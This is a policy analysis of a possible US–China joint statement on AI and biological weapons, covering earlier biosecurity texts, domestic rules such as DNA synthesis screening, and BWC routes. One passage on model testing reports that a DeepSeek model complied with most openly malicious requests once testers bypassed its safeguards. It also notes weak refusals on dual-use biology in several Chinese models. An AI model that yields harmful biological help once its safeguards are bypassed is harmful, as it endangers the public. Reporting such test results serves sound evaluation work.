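The most familiar danger of an unverified pledge is that it can make a country feel safer than it is. American spending on biodefense fell in the 1970s, after Nixon renounced biological weapons and the new treaty banned them, while the Soviet program grew. The treaty was probably only one reason for the cuts, since overall military budgets also shrank as the Vietnam War ended. But biodefense was easier to neglect once almost every major power had promised not to make the weapons.

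An unverified pledge between Washington and Beijing seems less likely to create false comfort now, because American officials already doubt they could verify any AI agreement with China. The public and legislators may be easier to reassure. A president who had just announced a historic agreement might also find it awkward to ask Congress for more money for vaccines and disease detection, even though these would protect people whether or not China kept its word.

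A violator could also use a pledge as cover. Leitenberg told Congress that the Soviet Union began a worldwide campaign of false accusations of American germ warfare in 1949, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The campaign continued for years after both countries joined the BWC, while the Soviet Union was running the world's largest biological weapons program. Membership let Soviet diplomats pose as defenders of the treaty their own government was breaking. An AI pledge would add little cover, because any government that wanted it could already point to its BWC membership.

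The most likely harm is new accusations. Scientists in both countries use AI in almost every branch of biology, so each government could easily find a military laboratory in the other country that uses it to study a dangerous pathogen. Without the pledge, this would be ordinary research with a possible hostile use, but with the pledge in place, a hostile official could call it evidence of a broken presidential promise. The accused government would then have to explain a classified project or leave the charge unanswered.

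Careful wording reduces this risk but can't remove it. The statement could say that using AI in biodefense is not itself a sign of a weapons program, and could commit each side to raise a concern privately before publicizing it. China's missed consultations on BWC compliance are a reason to doubt that commitment, and either government can ignore it whenever a public accusation is more useful.

Finally, negotiating a pledge takes up officials' limited time. If one uncontroversial sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year, a sentence on biological weapons could occupy the new AI dialogue for as long, leaving less time for practical work such as comparing tests of dangerous models. That time is easiest to justify if the pledge requires each government to do something it can show the other, such as issuing written orders to its laboratories by a fixed date.

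## Biosecurity texts that Chinese and Americans have already agreed

Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin jointly promised not to make biological weapons in Beijing in June 1998, in a statement that mostly concerned a protocol to the BWC. Since then, Chinese and American experts outside government have agreed on three more biosecurity texts. These cover far more subjects than the 1998 statement, including AI in the two most recent, but none includes a call for either government to renounce its own weapons work.

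### The Clinton–Jiang statement of 1998

On 27 June 1998, the United States and China each reaffirmed in their *Joint Statement on the Biological Weapons Convention* that they would strictly abide by the treaty and "shall not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons under any circumstances". They also promised to oppose the spread of these weapons and of the technology and equipment for making them. The official American text is in Public Papers of the Presidents (1998).

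The rest of the statement was about the protocol that BWC members were then negotiating. Clinton and Jiang wanted it to contain practical, affordable measures that would deter violations and improve transparency, and they promised to work together to finish the protocol soon. They also said the measures must take account of commercial secrets, "legitimate security needs" and national laws.

Both governments presented the protocol as the statement's main news. The Chinese embassy in Washington titled the text *Sino-U.S. Presidential Joint Statement on the Protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention*, according to the copy in "The World and Japan" Database.

 

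The White House (1998) likewise summarized the statement as a call to strengthen the treaty and conclude the protocol early. The promise not to make biological weapons only repeated what both countries had accepted when they joined the BWC.

The protocol was never adopted. Clinton and the Russian president made a similar appeal in September 1998 (*Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention on the Prohibition*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1998), but the Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001. China called the American position "neither fair nor reasonable", according to the Acronym Institute.

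The 1998 statement made it easy for either government to abandon the protocol negotiations. Clinton and Jiang had agreed that the protocol must take account of biodefense and commercial secrets, and the American objections included risks to both. A later administration could therefore withdraw and still claim to respect the statement's conditions.

The promise not to make weapons has lasted longer because it did not depend on the protocol, but there is little sign that it changed anything. The State Department still found China in violation of the treaty in 2005, despite Clinton's signature. That is some reassurance for officials who fear that a joint statement on AI would seem to clear the other side of violations.

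Negotiators could reuse the 1998 sentence and add a reference to AI. In it, each country spoke only about its own conduct, so neither had to vouch for the other. But the sentence leaves out research and anything private companies might do for a weapons program.

### How the Tianjin Guidelines came about

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are ten voluntary principles for people who work in biology. They began as a model code of conduct for biological scientists, which experts at Tianjin University drafted and China and Pakistan submitted to the BWC's Eighth Review Conference in 2016. *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (Wang, Song and Zhang, 2021) reports that at a workshop in Tianjin in June 2018, a former chair of the treaty's annual meetings suggested naming the proposal after the city.

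The Chinese proposal became a joint text in 2021. From January, Tianjin University worked on a new draft with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research center, and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 science academies. The center's *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers* lists two other models for the draft: the partnership's 2005 statement on biosecurity and The Hague Ethical Guidelines, a similar code for chemists.

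The organizers held online workshops on 8 April and 26 May. Their accounts of who took part differ:

- Wang and colleagues count more than 20 scientists from 16 countries.
- The Johns Hopkins center counts 21 experts from 15 countries at the April workshop.
- China's later letter to the United Nations refers to scientists from 21 countries.
- A commentary published by the InterAcademy Partnership mentions feedback from more than 20 countries.

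The higher figures may include people who sent comments without attending. The letter's author may also have confused 21 experts with 21 countries. By any of these counts, the group was small but international.

The US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry both supported the work, even though their governments spent that year trading accusations over Chinese toxin research and Fort Detrick. InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* describes "close liaison" with both but does not state whether either asked for changes.

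### The ten principles

The full text is in Zhang (2021), in *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*. In brief, the principles ask for the following:

1. Ethical standards: scientists should use biology for peaceful purposes and guard against its misuse.
2. Laws and norms: they should know and obey the rules on research, including the ban on biological weapons.
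3. Responsible conduct: they should act with integrity and be aware that others could use their work to develop weapons.
4. Research participants: they should protect the people and animals they study.
5. Research management: they should consider security risks at every stage, and their institutions should help set up oversight.
6. Education and training: they should learn the relevant rules and receive regular ethical training.
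7. Publication: they and scientific journals should balance the benefits of publishing results against the possible harm.
8. Public engagement: they should explain the benefits and risks of biology and correct misunderstandings.
9. Institutions: research, funding and regulatory bodies should keep their expertise, equipment and facilities from harmful use.
10. International cooperation: scientists and institutions should share good practice and offer help against biological threats.

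According to the Johns Hopkins center's slides, the guidelines define "scientists" to include people who fund, manage or oversee biological work, in both the public and private sectors. An army microbiologist and the official who pays for the laboratory would therefore both count.

But the principles offer little help to a scientist whose own government wants a weapon. They tell the scientist to respect the ban, but not how to refuse an order, whom to inform or what protection to expect afterwards. They never mention AI, although the measures they recommend against misuse cover biological data as well as equipment.

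### Endorsement by academies but not by governments

The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the guidelines on 7 July 2021. In September, the State Department called the endorsement "an excellent first step" toward getting scientific institutions to use them, according to the Arms Control Association. The department did not comment on China's decision to present the guidelines at a BWC meeting that month. This allowed the United States to praise the academies without supporting a Chinese diplomatic initiative.

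China wanted governments to endorse the text too. On 23 September, Ambassador Zhang Jun sent it to the UN Secretary-General and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct* (2021), which China submitted with Pakistan, asked the next Review Conference to endorse the guidelines and encourage their voluntary use. It also proposed that members exchange experience and report on the results at the following Review Conference, but none of these measures would have obliged any laboratory to change its rules.

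The Ninth Review Conference met in Geneva in late 2022. According to Tianjin University, the Chinese foreign ministry sponsored an event on 29 November to promote the guidelines, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security helped organize it. The center (2022) also urged members to endorse the guidelines.

Members did not endorse the guidelines. CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) reports that endorsement had broad support, but that negotiators removed it while trying to reach consensus. It does not identify an objector. Negotiators also dropped a database of offers of assistance and every reference to gender. CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) calls the outcome "consensus by deletion". Because they removed so much else, the deletion of the endorsement is poor evidence of strong opposition to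 the guidelines.

China described the result more favorably. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the guidelines had received wide support, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022). Her statement was consistent with the negotiations, but the conference's final document did not mention the guidelines.

By August 2026, the United States opposed even a weaker reference to the guidelines. A working group of BWC members was negotiating a draft report in which the group would "acknowledge" them. CBW Events' *WG9* (2026) reports that the American delegation proposed deleting that sentence. Iran suggested "take note" instead. China replied that earlier drafts had used "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

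The account gives no reason for the American position. Washington may not have wanted to give Beijing a diplomatic success. But CBW Events reported that the US delegation also held out that week over money from outside donors and the selection of scientific experts, so its objection to the guidelines may have had more to do with a general distrust of the draft than with China.

Outside the BWC, most evidence of the guidelines' use concerns publicity. They are available in six languages, and the InterAcademy Partnership reports that the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology sent them to its members. This evidence doesn't show whether any laboratory has stopped a dangerous project or changed its training because of the guidelines.

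The Hague guidelines for chemists did better, partly because the chemical weapons inspectorate commissioned and promoted them. Professional associations used them in training. The BWC has no comparable organization to promote a code for biologists or to conduct inspections when scientists ignore it.

### The NTI–CACDA statement of February 2026

NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) published a joint statement after a series of Track II talks on biosecurity. Jaime Yassif, an NTI vice president, and Dai Huaicheng, CACDA's secretary-general, signed it. NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) sets out seven priorities for "the international community":

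- cooperate to prevent non-state actors from misusing modern biology
- assess new biological risks together, including those from AI
- invest in safeguards for AI tools used in biology
- require makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and customers
- support experts who jointly develop standards for overseeing dual-use research
- develop rules against the creation of mirror life
- train the next generation of biosecurity specialists.

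The statement refers to AI and is more specific than the Tianjin Guidelines, especially on screening, which it recommends that governments make mandatory. But its opening paragraph presents the problem as misuse by non-state actors. Because the text mentions neither the BWC nor government weapons programs, the Chinese and US governments could adopt all seven priorities without discussing the work of their own military laboratories.

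The priority on mirror life is a partial exception. Mirror life means hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. NTI and CACDA agree that nobody should ever create them, and a ban on those terms would also apply to government laboratories, whatever the purpose of their work.

### The INHR/CNAS recommendations of December 2025

The other recent text came from a larger group. INHR, a Geneva organization with an American parent, runs a dialogue on military AI with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. The participants include retired generals, diplomats and company experts from 13 countries, among them the United States, China and Russia. In May 2024, they set up a working group on AI and biology.

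INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) contains 20 proposals. Fourteen organizations endorsed them, including Tianjin University's biosafety center and the Johns Hopkins center, which had together drafted the Tianjin Guidelines. The others included Concordia AI, St Petersburg State University and a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory. CNAS helped draft the recommendations, but its policy is not to endorse such documents. Participants acted as individuals and may not all agree with every recommendation.

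Eight of the 20 proposals, the largest group, cover safety testing and industry practice for powerful AI models, and the rest cover training, national policy and international cooperation. Under the proposals, governments would, for example, develop their own ability to test models for dangerous biological skills and consider when to restrict open release. They would also test models together with robots and other tools, since testing each one separately could miss what they can do in combination.

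Three of the recommendations concern governments more directly. INHR asks them to reaffirm the norm against creating biological weapons and to consider a process for giving BWC members scientific advice on the weapons risks of AI. This comes closer to addressing state programs than anything in the NTI–CACDA statement, but it would not commit a government to anything about its own use of AI.

INHR also warns government testers not to check whether an AI model's dangerous ideas work by making them in a laboratory, because doing so could create the threat they are trying to prevent. The advice is useful for biodefense, where researchers face the same temptation, and a government could adopt it as an order to its own staff.

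Each government should also name an official technical contact for AI and biology. This would be an easy way to start giving the September 2026 incident channel the technical support that Yang found missing.

### The four texts compared

| Text | Who agreed to it | Whom it addresses | Main subject | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton–Jiang statement, 1998 | The two presidents | Their own governments and the protocol negotiators | Renouncing biological weapons and finishing the protocol | The protocol failed, and the renunciation repeated existing duties |
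| Tianjin Guidelines, 2021 | Two university centers and a network of academies, with support from both foreign ministries | Scientists, institutions and governments | Responsible research | Academies endorsed them, but the 2022 Review Conference did not |
| INHR/CNAS recommendations, 2025 | INHR and 13 other organizations | Governments | AI models and biology | No known joint action by the two governments |
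| NTI–CACDA statement, 2026 | One American and one Chinese organization | The international community | Misuse by non-state actors | No known joint action by the two governments |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the newer texts, because governments have had little time to act on them. Track II talks can also influence officials without leaving a public record. For instance, Bessent's plan for a protocol on non-state actors overlaps with the NTI–CACDA statement, but there is no evidence that he took the idea from it.

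### Why agreement was possible

The experts mostly wrote about dangers, such as careless scientists and terrorists, that either country could face and neither government had to admit causing. Nobody had to settle the arguments over Fort Detrick or China's old weapons program first. Clinton and Jiang did write about governments, but they repeated a promise that both countries had already made and left the hard compliance questions for the protocol to resolve.

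It also helped that officials could support the experts' work without signing it. If the Tianjin draft had gone badly, either foreign ministry could have called it an academic exercise. But this also meant that neither ministry had to defend the text when it reached the BWC, and five years after supporting the drafting, the United States wanted to remove a sentence acknowledging the result.

The text began as a Chinese government proposal and carries the name of a Chinese city, which probably gave Beijing a reason to promote it but also made it easier for others to treat endorsement as a favor to China. A joint statement on AI would be less exposed to this problem if the US and Chinese governments drafted it together from the start and gave it a neutral name.

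### Whether codes for scientists are a precedent

The Tianjin Guidelines show that Chinese and American institutions can agree on language about biological weapons during a bitter public dispute, and that both foreign ministries will sometimes help. They are a weak precedent for a promise about state programs, because a code of conduct relies on laboratories and governments to restrain individuals who might misuse science. In a state program, the government directs the misuse and controls the scientists' pay, careers and access to information.

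At Biopreparat, for example, a code against weapons work would have given most researchers little reason to stop, because they reportedly did not know they were doing any. Better training might have led some of them to ask questions, but they would still have needed someone they could safely ask.

The 1998 statement is a much closer precedent because two presidents made promises about their own governments. It shows that such a text is possible even when Washington doubts China's record. The two governments agreed to renounce biological weapons in 1998 but have never agreed on how to check compliance, which suggests that renunciation is the easier step.

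The line on mirror life may be the more useful model for new commitments. It covers something that nobody should make for any reason, so an outsider who found it would not have to judge the scientists' intentions. Agreement was easier because no government is known to want such organisms. The two governments could not ban AI in biology entirely, because hospitals and vaccine makers need it, but they could look for a few specific AI-assisted projects that neither would ever carry out, even for defense.

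## Domestic rules in both countries that could back a joint statement

Both governments have rules on biological weapons, dangerous research and AI, and each could cite its own rules as evidence that it takes a joint statement seriously. But the two sets of rules match poorly. The United States has a severe criminal statute and a new system for checking orders of synthetic DNA, but the system covers only federally funded researchers. China has a broad biosecurity law that also covers private laboratories, but it does not require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Neither national government has a binding rule aimed at AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon, although California does.

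### What the United States requires

Congress banned biological weapons through the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which implements Article IV of the BWC. Under Section 175 of Title 18 of the US Code, anyone who knowingly develops, makes, stockpiles, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, or "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization" to do so, can go to prison for life. Possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies is a lesser offense, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Justice Department enforces both. The section does not mention AI, but knowingly running a model for a foreign weapons program would probably count as assistance.

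US rules on risky research come mainly from the president and work through funding. Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), covers gain-of-function research on infectious agents and toxins that could seriously harm society. It directs agencies to stop funding such research in countries of concern, such as China. At home, agencies must suspend funding for it at least until a new oversight policy is complete, though agency heads can make exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that an earlier policy, from 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Trump signed the order the day before, when universities had already prepared for the 2024 policy.

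The order binds anyone who accepts federal money for life-science research. The Department of Health and Human Services and other funding agencies must write its terms into every grant and contract. An institution that violates them can lose its current funding and become ineligible for new grants for up to five years. For privately funded research, the order called only for a strategy and, where the government lacked authority, a legislative proposal.

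The same order gave the White House 90 days to replace its rules on nucleic acid synthesis screening. The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), verify their customers, and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening systems. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. It takes full effect in October 2027.

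*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a report in China Science Daily, quotes critics who generally welcome the policy but see gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objects that it leaves out researchers without federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it applies only to new benchtop machines, so the many already in use remain a risk. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work. A later president could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

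Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. Both will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them, and NTI is already aiming for a combined bill in the next Congress. California has a narrower rule for its public universities. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies* describes an online list that helps the universities' staff find suppliers that meet an industry group's screening criteria.

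On AI itself, the federal government has mostly relied on plans and voluntary arrangements. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) has one section on biosecurity and another on testing the most advanced models for national security risks. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* summarizes the main biosecurity measure as mandatory, enforceable screening for federally funded institutions. The November policy largely implements that measure. The plan directs government agencies but does not bind companies.

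The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. It can draw on the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal agencies that tests AI for national security risks. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends that CAISI also test biological design tools, including noncommercial ones, and that Congress fund it to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* lists new legislation as one option for Congress, along with oversight of voluntary standards and industry frameworks. No known federal statute on catastrophic AI risk names biological weapons.

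California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act explicitly covers biological weapons. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

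The US government would find it awkward to cite these state laws in a joint statement with China. It does not control them, and in December 2025 Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws in court.

### What China requires

China's main law in this area is the Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021 and which the legislature amended in April 2024, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. In the original version, available in English as China Daily's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), Article 61 bans developing, making, acquiring, storing, possessing or using biological weapons, and instigating, financing or assisting such work by others. The law defines the weapons much as the BWC does and includes agents produced "from any source or by any method", so it also covers agents designed with AI.

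China's Biosecurity Law leaves criminal penalties to other statutes. Under the Criminal Law, illegally making, trading or storing infectious pathogens in a way that endangers the public carries three to ten years in prison, and serious cases can bring life imprisonment or the death penalty.

The law sorts biotechnology research into three risk classes. Only legally established organizations in China may do medium- or high-risk research, and they must first get approval or register it. Experiments with highly dangerous microbes need permission from health or agriculture authorities at the provincial level or above. An organization that does prohibited research faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or more if it made large illegal gains, and the people responsible can be banned from the field for life.

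These Chinese rules are binding regardless of who funds the work. A private company in Shenzhen has to follow the Biosecurity Law, while a private company in Boston that takes no federal money can largely ignore Executive Order 14292. China's enforcement may be weaker than its written rules. Asia Centre for Health Security's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026) lists consistency between ministries as an area that still needs work.

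China's newest biotechnology rules concern medicine. Caixin Global's *China moves to tighten oversight of cutting edge biomedical therapies* (2026) describes Order No. 818, a binding State Council regulation in force since 1 May 2026, and draft rules from the National Health Commission on approving new treatments for patients. According to the law firm Fangda Partners, the regulation initially covers five fields, including cell and gene therapies. It could help protect patients from unsafe treatments but would add little to a promise about weapons.

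The largest gap is in gene synthesis screening. China's Biosecurity Law requires buyers to register purchases of listed equipment and biological materials, and bars individuals from buying them. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that China has no compulsory national screening system, though parts of the law could plausibly support a requirement. Two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and GenScript, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to screening orders and customers. Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *基因合成筛查的机制及应用*, argue that China should soon build its own screening system. They work at Tianjin University, where the Tianjin Guidelines began, so the idea has support among specialists the Chinese government already listens to.

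China's best-known text on AI risk, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is voluntary. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework* dates version 2.0 to 15 September 2025. DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) reports that the first version, from 2024, told developers not to train models on sensitive data about biological weapons. Version 2.0 goes further, with a passage in China Daily warning that extremists or terrorists could use AI to learn how to design and make biological weapons.

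The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the committee behind the framework China's most influential AI standards body and notes that version 2.0 includes a system for grading risks. The grading system could eventually shape binding rules, but the framework sets no penalty for developers who ignore it. Chinese agencies released a later update in September 2026, which Guo cited when a reporter asked about biological weapons.

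The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issues the country's binding AI rules. Since August 2023, its interim measures on generative AI have required security assessments for services that can influence public opinion. Under technical guidance from February 2024, which companies use to prepare for these assessments, providers should watch for models that could help make biological or chemical weapons. A recommended national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The detailed tests in the 2024 guidance mostly concern political content, discrimination and privacy, so passing them is weak evidence of how a model handles dangerous biology.

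### The rules matched by function

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | **Voluntary:** CAISI tests models by agreement with developers. **Binding in California:** large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the state attorney general enforces this. | **Voluntary:** the AI Safety Governance Framework has no enforcer. **Binding:** the Cyberspace Administration requires security assessments of some public AI services, but these mostly concern other risks. |
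| Synthesis screening | **Binding on recipients of federal life-science funding**, in full from October 2027. NIST tests screening systems, and funding agencies can withdraw money. **Voluntary** for other buyers. | **Voluntary:** some large suppliers screen orders. **Binding:** buyers register purchases of listed items with government departments. |
| Oversight of risky research | **Binding as a condition of federal funding.** Health and Human Services and other funding agencies enforce it. | **Binding on public and private organizations.** Health, science and agriculture authorities enforce it. |
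| Criminal penalties | **Binding:** up to life in prison under Section 175. The Justice Department enforces it. | **Binding:** up to life in prison or death under the Criminal Law. Police, prosecutors and courts enforce it. |

The two countries' criminal bans are the closest match. Their research rules have similar aims but differ in scope, and a joint statement could describe both sets without claiming they are equivalent. Model testing is harder to pair, because the American tests that matter most for biology are voluntary and China's compulsory assessments mostly cover other things.

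### Synthesis screening as a parallel commitment

DNA orders are the most useful pair for a worked example because a rival can see some of the results. Screening also suits the "demonstrated" cooperation that ChinaTalk favors. The two governments could issue these statements on the same day:

- "The United States requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers."
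- "China requires organizations to register purchases of listed biological materials and equipment, and prohibits individuals from buying them."

The American statement would become fully accurate in October 2027, and China's already describes its law. The two are not equivalent, because registering a purchase does not check whether a DNA sequence is dangerous. China could narrow the gap as the United States has, by telling state-funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. That would probably take an instruction from the agencies that fund science, not a new law. It would also be a partial step toward the mandatory screening that NTI and CACDA recommended in February.

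China could observe much of the American system. The policy is public, and 王 described its contents and weaknesses to Chinese readers within a week. NIST's standards and its list of certified suppliers should show whether the system is working. Chinese companies would also have to qualify before selling to American universities. If NIST lets them apply, Beijing could learn from them how strict the tests are. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects screening to spread abroad more through commercial pressure, driven by access to the American market, than through diplomacy.

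The United States could see less of the Chinese system. It could read the control lists, check which suppliers had joined the industry consortium and follow any fines that Chinese authorities announced, but it could not tell how often officials looked at the purchase register. If China adopted screening, an independent organization could test Chinese suppliers and publish the results. ChinaTalk suggests groups such as IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit based in Switzerland, as intermediaries.

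The governments would also have to agree on what to count. Suppose a country has 20 suppliers and the two largest fill 80% of its orders. If only those two pass an outside check, the country could report either that 10% of its suppliers are verified or that verified suppliers handle 80% of orders. The second figure is more informative, but ChinaTalk notes that companies are reluctant to release data on orders.

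This matters particularly for China. ChinaTalk says China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers. *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (Zhang, 2025) values the Chinese market in 2023 at 0.9 billion yuan, about 13% of the world total of 7.16 billion. Many Chinese providers are therefore probably small, although the two sources may count different things. A small company that does not screen would barely affect the percentage of orders covered, but a determined buyer needs only one such company.

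Some weaknesses would remain even if both countries screened every order. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that screening systems built around known pathogens may miss sequences that AI has redesigned. Buyers could also order from other countries. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, find that many suppliers, especially in poorer countries, are not explicitly required to screen.

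Executive Order 14292 cites China as a place where the United States cannot reasonably expect biosafety enforcement, so American negotiators should leave the order's text out of a joint document. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University as saying that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone. Two separate statements would meet that objection better than a single text based on the NIST standards.

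### How Chinese and American models handle biological requests

Model testing could become a second parallel commitment, but the published comparisons would make early talks tense. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The figures combine many kinds of harmful requests, so they do not show how large the gap is in biology.

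In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other his company had tested at withholding dangerous information about biological weapons. He added that he did not think the models of the time were truly dangerous in this way. DeepSeek competes with Anthropic, and the comment came without a full report that others could check.

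ChinaTalk wrote in 2026 that leading Chinese models perform about as well as Western ones on tests of dual-use biology but have much weaker safeguards. The evaluation of Kimi K2.5 mentioned earlier found a similar gap in refusals.

In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory also published tests of models from both countries, grading their risks as green, yellow or red. It could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and it said that firmer conclusions would need more detailed study. Compared with the American tests, this finding makes the danger look less like a purely Chinese failing.

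Models change every few months, so the 2025 figures may no longer describe the ones now available. If CAISI and a Chinese laboratory ran the same tests on new models, each government could report its own results without relying on a rival's account. The results would show how well a model refuses dangerous requests from the public, but they would be of almost no use in judging a defense ministry that runs its own copy.

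### Where the rules stop

American and Chinese rules mostly bind companies, universities and civilian scientists. Governments keep dangerous materials from private groups by regulating the people who sell and study those materials, so these rules would give real support to a promise about terrorists, such as the one Bessent has described, but much less to a promise about military laboratories.

American penalties for risky research, such as the loss of federal grants, are a serious threat to a university, but an army laboratory belongs to the government that would have to impose them. The suspension in Executive Order 14292 can cover research that the Pentagon funds. However, agency heads report any exceptions to the White House science office, not to the public, and the order's public reports must not compromise national security. California's AI law also excludes risks from "lawful activity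 of the federal government".

China's exemption is more direct. Article 87 of the Biosecurity Law has the Central Military Commission regulate the armed forces' biosecurity activities separately, "under the principles provided by this Law". Another article keeps biosecurity information secret if the state has classified it. The Cyberspace Administration's generative AI measures do not apply to organizations that develop models without offering them to the public, so a military institute with an internal system would be exempt.

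China's military still takes part in civilian biosecurity policy. Article 11 of LexisNexis China's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* gives a military body a place in the national biosecurity coordination system, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the Defense Ministry among the agencies that implement the BWC domestically. A promise negotiated through that system would at least reach officials who deal with the armed forces, although those officials might have no authority over military research.

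Of these rules, the criminal bans apply most directly to state programs. Section 175 makes no exception for federal employees, and Article 61 of the Biosecurity Law bans biological weapons in general terms, so a scientist who worked on a state program could in principle be prosecuted in either country. But US federal prosecutors answer to the president, and China's military has its own prosecutors and courts under the Central Military Commission. Neither country is likely to prosecute anyone for working on a program that its leader has approved.

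Rules inside the armed forces would better support a promise about state programs. The Pentagon's Directive 2060.01 already requires military activities to comply with arms control agreements, including the BWC, and provides for internal reviews when compliance is in doubt. The Pentagon could announce that these reviews cover the use of AI in biodefense, and the Central Military Commission could publish an order applying Article 61 to its own laboratories' use of AI. Each government could then read the other's rules, though it would still have to trust that the laboratories followed them.

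## Raising AI at the Biological Weapons Convention

The United States and China can each publish rules for their own laboratories without consulting anyone else. They could also raise AI with the treaty's other 187 members at the BWC's meetings in Geneva. Their options there range from filing a short paper to changing how every member interprets the treaty. The more ambitious options need the consent of governments that have their own disputes with the United States or China.

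### Four routes into the treaty's work

A joint working paper would be the easiest way to raise AI at the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Any member can submit one, alone or with others, without anyone else's approval. Members submitted 44 papers at their annual meeting in December 2025, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). China wrote one with Malaysia, and Russia filed another on behalf of 18 governments, including China, but the United States and China submitted none together. A joint paper on AI could reproduce the two governments' promises and invite other members to make the same ones. It would create no obligations, but it would put a US–China text on the treaty's official record.

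The two governments could also ask the next Review Conference to include a sentence in its final document such as "The Conference reaffirms that Article I applies to agents and toxins that anyone designs, alters or selects with artificial intelligence." The sentence would stay in the document only if no member objected.

Another possibility is a scientific advisory body that reviews AI. The BWC has no such body, and its members have relied on ad hoc expert panels and occasional papers from national delegations (International Science Council, 2025). By contrast, the chemical weapons inspectorate's scientific advisers already have a temporary working group on AI, which held its third meeting in September 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

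Members could also add questions about AI to the yearly confidence-building reports, such as whether a biodefense laboratory uses AI to predict how pathogens could change. Either government can volunteer this information now, but changing the report forms takes a collective decision.

| Route | Who has to agree | Earliest realistic date | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint working paper | The United States and China | Any BWC meeting | The official record |
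| Sentence in a final document | All members at the Review Conference | 2027 | The agreed reading of Article I |
| Scientific review of AI | All members, both to create the body and to choose its broad themes | After the 2027 conference | The technical advice available to members |
| New questions in the yearly reports | All members | After a review of the forms that could begin in 2027 | The information members agree to exchange |

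### Why one sentence matters

BWC Review Conferences can record how members understand the treaty, though they cannot amend it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of its members' later agreements about its meaning. A sentence on AI that every BWC member accepted would therefore carry more legal weight than the same sentence in a statement by the US and Chinese presidents, and it would also cover all other members, including Russia and Iran.

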